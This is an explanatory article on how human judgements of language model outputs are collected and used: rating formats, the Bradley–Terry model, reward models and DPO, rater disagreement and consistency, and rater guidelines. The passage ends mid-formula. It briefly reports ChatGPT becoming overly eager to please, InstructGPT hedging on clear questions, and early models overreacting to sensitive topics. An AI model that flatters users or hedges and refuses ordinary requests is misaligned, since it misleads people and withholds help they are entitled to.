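# Collecting human judgements of language model outputs: single ratings and group deliberation

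## How human judgements of model outputs are collected and used

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, called the prompt. Nobody has found a formula that identifies good replies, so developers ask people to judge them and use the judgements to train and test models. Usually one person makes each judgement, working alone and quickly, with little information beyond the prompt and the replies. Members of juries and citizens' assemblies, by contrast, receive evidence and discuss it before deciding. Whether evidence and discussion would also improve judgements of model outputs depends partly on what those judgements consist of and how they are used.

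### One prompt, two responses

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training language models from human feedback, gives a small case. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and adds that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B puts the colour down to light interacting "with the atmosphere and stuff" and leaves it at that. A rater reads both and picks A. (A rater is anyone who judges model outputs: a paid crowdworker, an expert, a user, a member of the public.)

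The rater has made a comparison by judging which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. The comparison is also a single rating, because the rater had no contact with other raters. The software stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Thousands of these triples make up preference data.

A triple doesn't record how much better A was, or whether the rater knew any physics. It also doesn't show that A is correct. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the chosen response is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts preference labels with the labels in a mathematical dataset. A preference label is a judgement that somebody made under particular instructions, in a particular culture, and perhaps short of time.

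### Rating formats

Raters comparing two responses may press one of two buttons or mark a point on a graded scale, where 1 might mean that A is much better, 3 a tie and 5 that B is much better. In early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favour one response. Lambert reports that training then used only which response they favoured, not by how much. Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, has four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, point out that most designs give raters no way to reject both responses, which is a particular problem when the question is whether a response is harmful.

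A rater can also rank more than two responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so a ranking of nine, the longest that Kirk and colleagues record, yields 36. These comparisons all come from one person looking at one prompt, so they should not be counted as independent opinions.

With a numerical score, the rater sees one response and gives it, say, 4 out of 5. Some raters are stricter than others, so the same response may get a 4 from one person and a 3 from another. Asking raters to pick the better of two responses avoids this problem, since a strict rater and a lenient one can disagree about every score and still agree on which response is better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they built the site of that name, now called Arena, around comparisons because they saw no way to set a consistent grading standard for so many users.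 Scores remain useful as extra information, and developers can turn them into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a lower-scoring one.

A thumbs up or down is a score with two values and has the same weakness. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. These ratings are easy to collect, though, because users give them while using the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, said the company had used these ratings as an additional signal in training. OpenAI also looks at them, along with side-by-side preferences, when it tests a new model on a small group of users.

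A rubric specifies what the rater should look for. One kind is a checklist on which every item is either met or not, as in the prompts that *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives to a model acting as judge. For the sky question, the items might be that the response is one sentence long, names the scattering of light, and explains why the sky is blue and not red. Response A meets all three, if the third is read generously, and response B meets only the first. Another kind of rubric describes each point of a scale in words. *MENLO* (2025), which deals with how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, has people write separate five-point guidelines for each aspect of quality. With both kinds, the criteria are set in advance, and the rater judges only whether a response meets them.

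Raters can also write comments, edit a response or mark the words that are wrong. This feedback carries more information than a click but takes more work to collect and use.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Training needs numbers, and a heap of choices is not yet a number. The usual bridge is a model for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

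P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks A over B. r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Raters never enter these scores, which can be any numbers, including negative ones. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, and the formula converts any difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1.

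Suppose response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 2 would give 0.88. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula. A score therefore means nothing on its own, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading such scores as absolute measurements.

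In practice, developers know the choices but not the scores, so they look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen output. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Developers fit the model by making the average penalty as small as possible.

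*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), one number captures quality, only the difference between scores matters, and choices are independent of one another and unaffected by who made them. The *Guide* acknowledges that real preferences often break these assumptions. The assumption that the rater has no effect matters most for comparing single ratings with discussion, since the formula has a symbol for each response but none for the rater. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the fitted difference is about 1, whether all 100 were mildly unsure or 73 were certain of A and 27 were certain of B.

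### Where the judgement goes

Human raters never see most of the responses a model writes in training, so a reward model predicts how highly people would rate them. To build one, developers take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it with the penalty just described so that chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used a reward model to build InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. In the last stage, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of human judges,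 and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues say that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not "human values" in any broader sense.

The reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what the raters saw, so developers usually subtract a penalty from its score when the language model drifts from its starting point. A constant, β, sets the penalty's weight.

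It is possible to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal, a high reward with limited drift, and show that the best possible language model for any reward r satisfies

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. Z(x) takes a great deal of computation to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. Responses A and B answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, leaving only probabilities that can be computed from the two models. Suppose β = 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B. The difference in reward is 0.5 × (log 2 − log 0.5), about 0.69, and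 the formula gives A a two-in-three chance of winning. Training raises the formula's probability for the preferred response across all the recorded choices, with most weight on the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Developers took until about autumn 2023 to find workable data and settings, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6*, after which the method spread quickly among open models.

Judgements also serve as test scores. The simplest is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a rival on prompts kept out of its training. A leaderboard combines many such comparisons. On Arena, the visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes feed a Bradley–Terry ranking, and votes on named models do not count towards it. The formula is the one above, except that r now describes a whole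 model rather than one response. LMArena released the ranking software in *Arena-Rank*. It prints each rating with a margin of uncertainty, and in the sample output the top model has a rating of 1124, with a 95% interval from 1118 to 1131. The interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes, so it would be just as narrow if every voter had misread the responses in the same way.

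All these uses take only the choice itself as input. A choice made in five seconds and one made after an hour of argument look the same in the data unless someone records how each was made and weights them differently. Without that weighting, a more careful procedure can improve the results only by changing which choices people make.

### Ways of collecting a judgement

A single rating takes the least effort. In a majority vote, several raters judge the same item independently, without any new information, and the answer most of them gave is kept. In an informed rating, the rater still decides alone but first receives evidence, tools or background material, such as a page on the scattering of light.

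In deliberation, raters exchange reasons before making a final judgement. They can do this in writing and at different times, with each rater noting why one output seemed better, reading the others' notes, and then keeping or changing their choice. A live discussion requires raters to be available at the same time, but lets them question each other. Afterwards, each rater judges again individually in a revote. For a group verdict, raters instead give one joint judgement, so they have to settle their differences or outvote someone.

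The most elaborate arrangement is a mini-public, a small group, often chosen by lottery, that mirrors a population and deliberates on its behalf. It suits contested questions, such as how a model should respond when users ask about abortion, rather than settled matters of fact. It would more naturally produce a guideline for judging many responses than a verdict on a single pair.

| Method | Added information | Discussion | Joint decision |
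|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | no | no | no |
| Majority vote | no | no | no, a count of separate answers |
| Informed rating | yes | no | no |
| Written reasons | optional | yes, in writing | no |
| Live discussion with revote | usually | yes | no |
| Group verdict | usually | yes | yes |
| Mini-public | yes | yes | usually |

Group deliberation can add information, discussion and a joint decision to individual judgement, and organisers often combine all three. A mini-public, for example, may hear experts, talk for two days and vote on a recommendation. If its judgement turns out better than that of people who answered a questionnaire at home, the reading material alone might explain the gain. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers would have to compare the group with people who read the same material but did not talk. They could measure the effect of the joint decision by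 comparing the group's verdict with a count of the votes its members cast individually after the discussion. A group of five should also be compared with the majority vote of five people working separately, because pooling five judgements may improve on one even without discussion. The deliberative poll surveys people before and after they receive information and talk, so it omits the joint decision but still combines information with discussion.

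### Four measures

Accuracy applies where a right answer exists, and is the share of judgements that match a reference label, the answer treated as correct. An expert could supply a reference label for the sky question, but for many prompts no one can. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says developers use preferences in that situation, for example to judge which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

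Agreement is how often raters give the same judgement on the same item. It is easy to compute because researchers don't need to know the right answer, but this also makes it easy to overrate. Two raters who choose between A and B by tossing coins will agree about half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. Raters who share a misconception will agree almost perfectly even though their judgements are wrong.

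When people differ over values, the judgements need to be representative, meaning that they reflect the range of views in the population they are meant to cover. This aim can conflict with reaching agreement. If a group starts out divided seven to three and ends unanimous, the data no longer show that three of the ten people disagreed at first. That may not be a loss if the three changed their minds because they heard a good argument, but it is a loss if they gave in because they were tired or outnumbered.

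The remaining measure is cost per usable judgement, the total spent on recruiting, paying, informing and moderating raters, divided by the number of judgements good enough to keep. It counts only usable judgements because buyers of preference data expect to discard a good part of the early batches. The cost also depends on whether a group returns one verdict or individual votes. Three raters who talk for twenty minutes use an hour of paid time, which yields one judgement if they return a group verdict and three if they each vote again. Those three judgements are no longer independent, however, so a reward model trained on them as separate evidence counts the same conversation three times.

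## Why raters disagree and what a judgement is meant to measure

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt from MultiPref, a public set of preference data, that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other begins a list of methods. The four raters who compared them disagreed. Whether their disagreement is a fault in the data depends on what the developer wanted from them. At least one rater was wrong if the developer already has a policy on such questions, but the split may be the right result if the developer wants to know what the public thinks.

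### Three roles for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In the first, extension, raters stand in for a developer that has its own views but no time to judge thousands of pairs of outputs. In the second, evidence, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about the world or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, they settle the question because they represent the wider population, and the developer has a reason to comply even if it disagrees.

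The pet prompt calls for different people and a different question in each case:

| Role | Whom to ask | What to ask them | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to judge as the developer would | Which response best fits company policy? | The one the developer would have given |
| Evidence about facts | Vets and animal trainers | Given what you know, is this advice sound? | A true one |
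| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this response offensive? | An accurate estimate of how opinion divides |
| Authority | A randomly chosen, representative group | Should the system be able to give this response? | Any reasonable decision, fairly reached |

According to Coyne, a lone rater has no authority in this sense. A group can gain it by being representative, but only if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

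The raters' role also determines how to check their work. If they are standing in for the developer, it can compare their labels with ones it wrote itself and overrule them when they differ. High agreement is a good sign when raters are standing in for the developer or reporting facts, because there is a standard for them to converge on. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test when raters are giving opinions or exercising authority, because there is no reason to expect it and a developer that rewards it will lose the minority's views. A majority vote is usually good enough for facts, but an estimate of public opinion needs the percentage of raters who gave each answer.

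In practice, researchers mix these roles. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. These practices fit the extension role. But they also told the contractors to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards, and Coyne suspects that instructions like these explain some of the low agreement in preference data. Anthropic, in work published the same year, let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this as the evidence role. But Anthropic said its goal was to evaluate training techniques, so it may not have settled on any role for its raters.

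Some combinations are contradictory. For example, a company can't consistently claim that its raters speak for the public while removing those who disagree with the company. Evidence and authority are more compatible. A jury's verdict carries weight both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the jurors were picked at random. The question "Which response is better?" combines judgements of different qualities, which Coyne advises collecting separately. The developer would decide whether a model should sound excited or neutral, people with relevant expertise would check a medication dose, and a representative group would decide whether the model should take a stance on a political controversy.

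Discussion suits some of these roles better than others. Raters who are trying to guess the developer's view gain little from talking unless one of them knows it. Raters looking for a fact gain if one of them knows it and can convince the rest. Discussion can distort a survey of public opinion, because people who have spent an hour arguing no longer resemble the public that hasn't. Members of a group with authority to decide normally hear one another's reasons before voting.

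### What the disagreements are about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets whose creators had kept the individual judgements. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four raters. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between a rater's scores for the two responses serves as that rater's preference. The researchers called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

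The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What raters differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which of several valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
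| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model was able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response, in character, describes the server as robust and scalable, while the other just prints a command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues find that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than from error. In their tests, standard reward models favoured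 one response about as strongly on pairs where raters diverged as on pairs where they agreed.

The study is more convincing about what raters could reasonably disagree over than about why these particular raters did. Three of the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, without anyone asking the raters. When the three independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Two responses almost always differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a careless click could easily be attributed to length.

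Agreement varies by subject, which is better evidence against carelessness as the main cause of disagreement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 5,651 comparisons, each judged independently by three experts. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.48 on science and technology, but only 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. Experts who were merely tired or bored would have no obvious reason to disagree more about the arts than about the law. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists agreement rates from earlier studies of 73–77% for summaries, 63% for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% for music, but warns that such percentages are not directly comparable.

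### Is there a preference to measure?

Both explanations so far, error and differing tastes, assume that raters have a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that they always do. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from three other kinds. The rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording or mood might have reversed it. A measurement artefact occurs when the rater misuses the scale or doesn't read the model's response. A genuine preference is stable over time and across wordings, though it may be weak.

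To tell them apart, the researchers propose consistency tests, such as showing a rater the same item again later, rewording it, or reversing the order of the responses. They ran versions of the repetition and rewording tests on existing data. PRISM contains people's scores for responses in their conversations with models. For *PluriHarms* (2026), raters based in the United States scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

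In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response, by the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

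These labels are interpretations, because the researchers inferred what raters were thinking from the content of the exchanges. They treated greetings as offering no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that all 18 generic exchanges were labelled non-attitudes. They also selected the cases for inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

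In their wider counts, Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent scores in 20% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, but these figures don't show how often raters contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical responses, and a rater who scores two different responses differently hasn't contradicted herself. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and for four of them the researchers themselves thought one prompt deserved a higher score than the other.

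The other three PluriHarms pairs are a cleaner test, because the researchers judged that only the wording differed. Even so, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One pair is about how to reverse-engineer an app for security research. 22% of raters gave its two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the differences cancelled out. Another pair is about how to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. One rater gave the first version 100 and the second 0, and the averages were 80 and 65. Using more raters would have evened out the instability in the app scores but would not have removed the gap in the reactor scores. The reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent, though. One mentions rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other mentions maximising power output, which sounds a little more like an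 engineering goal.

### What inconsistency can show

An inconsistent rater may still have a preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest using comparisons, which resemble most training data more closely than harm scores do. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first judged one response only slightly better, they favoured it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance in so small a sample.

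Suppose that a person picks response A with probability p each time she sees the pair. Her two choices will match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which matches the observed rate. So people could be favouring the same output in each pair four times out of five. The rate would also be 0.68 if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Repeated judgements would show which output people favour in the first case, but in the second there is no preference to find on most pairs. A single retest isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

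Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defended. But they object to models that treat a weak preference, a non-attitude and a reaction to wording as the same kind of noise. How consistently raters answer also seems to depend on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, a narrower question than which is better. When they saw the same pairs later in reverse order, they gave the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

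### What filtering removes

The most striking number in the paper by Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Their measure of inconsistency here doesn't use repeated items. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and for each rater and theme they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

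A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across prompts picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but a discerning rater could get the same result. For example, raters gave an average score of 28 to a privacy prompt about how a school records and shares grades, and 51 to one about what personal details the school keeps on pupils aged about 13. The researchers had expected a gap in that direction. Making such distinctions raises a rater's variance within the theme, whereas a rater who gives every privacy prompt a 90 has no variance and counts as perfectly consistent.

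The filter also changes the mix of opinions. Raters in the more consistent half scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average, so removing the other half removes mostly lenient people. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, 17 labels changed when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Without reference labels, nobody can say which labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

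The researchers checked whether the filter singles out a particular kind of person, and found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. This is some reassurance that the filter would not silence one demographic group, but less that it would not silence unusual views, which people of any background can hold. The researchers concede that some apparently incoherent ratings may reflect "idiosyncratic value systems". PluriHarms offers similar evidence, since its predictions of harm ratings were significantly more accurate when tailored to the individual than when based on consensus. If the ratings were mostly noise, knowing who gave them should not have helped. Part of the gain may come from knowing which raters are strict and which are lenient, but strictness about harm is itself a view.

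Repeating items is a fairer way to filter raters, because it compares each rater only with herself, so someone who consistently holds a minority view will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. Whether to drop raters who contradict themselves still depends on their role. A developer collecting facts can drop them with little loss, but this is harder to justify if the raters are meant to represent the public, since undecided citizens also get a vote.

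A consistency test will not detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive while her colleagues take it to mean informative. To find that out, researchers have to ask raters how they understood the question or let them explain their choices to one another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that deliberation may make unsettled preferences firmer, but they did not test this.

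### Matching remedies to causes

What helps with a disagreement between raters depends on its cause. Extra votes help when raters make mistakes independently. If each of five raters is wrong one time in five, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Extra votes don't help when raters share the same mistake. More information helps only if some raters lacked it, and discussion helps only if there is something to clear up. Crowdsourcing researchers make roughly this distinction when they separate resolvable from irresolvable disagreement. The table applies this to the pet prompt and adds a row for raters who have no settled preference.

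| Cause of the split | How it might arise on the pet prompt | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater skims both responses and picks the longer one | Repeat the item, or include one with an obvious answer | More votes |
| Missing facts | A rater doesn't know how animals react to being hit | Provide evidence and see whether choices change | Information |
| Misread criterion | One rater takes "better" to mean answering the question as asked, another to mean giving good advice | Ask for reasons | Clearer instructions, or discussion |
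| No settled preference | A rater has never thought about it and would choose differently next week | Repeat or reword the item | An option to say "unsure", or a record of how strong the preference is |
| Differing values | Raters accept the same facts and read the question alike, but disagree about whether owners may use force | See whether the split survives information and discussion | None, so record the split |

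## Collecting single ratings

Some disagreement between raters comes from how a developer collects the ratings, and careful collection can prevent it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and later projects borrowed much of their procedure. The researchers wrote guidelines, recruited and trained raters, had them compare pairs of summaries, and checked the results. To get through more pairs, they usually collected only one rating for each.

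### Writing the guidelines

The summarisation researchers first did many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They gave no firm rules for trading one quality off against another.

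OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters rules for weighing helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final tests, raters normally had to favour the more truthful and harmless response. They could choose a much more helpful one if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they had to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. But while collecting the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the model was trained and tested by different standards.

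Guidelines can also have unintended effects on a model. OpenAI had told raters to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was fairly clear. When a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect their instruction partly caused the hedging.

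DeepMind asked raters narrower questions when it built Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 short rules for Sparrow, including one against giving financial advice. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several responses. Raters didn't always agree on whether Sparrow had broken a rule, even though the rules were specific.

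*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives a rough idea of how much agreement improves when raters answer narrower questions. Crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. To give an overall preference, a rater has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and two people can differ on that while agreeing about both qualities. If raters judge the qualities separately, the developer has to make this decision when combining the two sets of answers in training.

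Other projects deliberately left more to the rater. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers little guidance, though it did tell them that "lying isn't helpful" (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues gave no guidance on what makes a response good because they wanted to record differences of opinion.

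### Recruiting and training raters

To screen raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI checked applicants' agreement with the researchers, had them write replies to delicate prompts, and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they could recognise offensive speech. OpenAI then hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening. This group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. Screening evidently didn't raise agreement, though it may have found raters who were better at noticing harmful content.

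Anthropic chose raters by their writing. It started with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. Anthropic hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light checking, but the crowd was small because so few people did most of the work.

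PRISM has a much wider range of raters. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. Their sample included 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited the rest of the world through 33 separate studies. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

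New raters usually need practice. In the summarisation project, raters went through paid training, where they sometimes found out immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Sparrow's raters took an interactive tutorial and answered questions that tested whether they understood the task.

Professional workforces, usually supplied by specialised data companies, make the judgements for today's most popular models. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that the buyer and the supplier agree on long instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The supplier then delivers the data in weekly batches, often over about six weeks, and the buyer uses the first batches to correct misunderstandings. The responses should come from the model in training or a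 closely related one, so data that the buyer can't use promptly goes out of date. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. Outsiders therefore know more about the projects of 2020 to 2022 than about the ratings behind current models.

### Showing the responses

Raters may favour whichever response is on the left, so developers shuffle the positions. Suppose a rater would pick A with probability p if position made no difference, and being on the left adds b to a response's chances while being on the right subtracts b. If A appears equally often on each side, its overall chance is

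½(p + b) + ½(p − b) = p

Shuffling therefore removes the bias from a model's overall win rate, but not from an individual comparison, which a rater sees in only one order. If p is 0.55 and b is 0.1, A has a 65% chance of winning on the left and a 45% chance on the right.

Some procedures take raters a long time. The summarisation raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post, because someone who knows the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. The InstructGPT raters scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. After that, they ranked all the responses to the prompt, usually four to nine.

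Other raters judge responses during a conversation. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote a message, saw two responses, chose one and continued from there, which typically gave about four comparisons per conversation. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful response each time. This was a good way to find weaknesses, but the data contained few examples of handling a harmful request well once a conversation had gone wrong. Some early models overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

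PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts. Up to four models replied, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that participants would not fix on a number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to stop length from affecting the scores.

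### What the agreement figures measure

To monitor their raters, the summarisation researchers took 10–20% of each person's comparisons from a shared pool. They showed raters the cases on which they disagreed, and dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether raters' standards had drifted, most batches also included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones. How often raters preferred the human-written summaries stayed roughly constant. Raters could also discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, so not all of these were strictly single ratings.

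The published agreement figures look similar but compare different people:

| Data | Scale | Raters per item | Agreement | Between whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | about 64,000 comparisons | usually 1 | 72% | Two raters |
| InstructGPT | rankings for about 33,000 prompts | usually 1 | 72.6% | Two screened raters |
| Anthropic | about 162,000 comparisons | 1 | about 63% | A crowdworker and an Anthropic researcher |
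| PRISM | 68,371 scored responses | 1 | none | Each participant scored responses to their own prompts |

Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which its researchers suspected were unrepresentative. In the summarisation project, on one set of pairs, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, while raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The researchers concluded that many of the comparisons were difficult and subjective. They agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected their mistakes, or it may only have made their answers more alike.

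Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two raters are each right with probability p and make mistakes independently. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the same formula as for one person's repeated choices. An agreement rate of 73% therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, or less if the raters share some mistakes. Checking raters against experts comes closer to measuring accuracy, provided the experts are right. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human raters matched domain experts about 70% of the time, and AI raters about 64%.

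A rater may also be inconsistent because the responses vary. For *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) generated five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, always using the same two models. Raters picked the same model across an article's pairs only 46% of the time. Each choice may have been sensible, since a model that writes the better summary once can write the worse one next time. Asking more people about a single pair would make it clearer which summary is better, but not which model is better.

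### When a majority vote helps

If a single rating is too unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask more people. Suppose three raters judge the same pair independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. With seven raters, the majority is right if at least four are:

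P(majority right) = 35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

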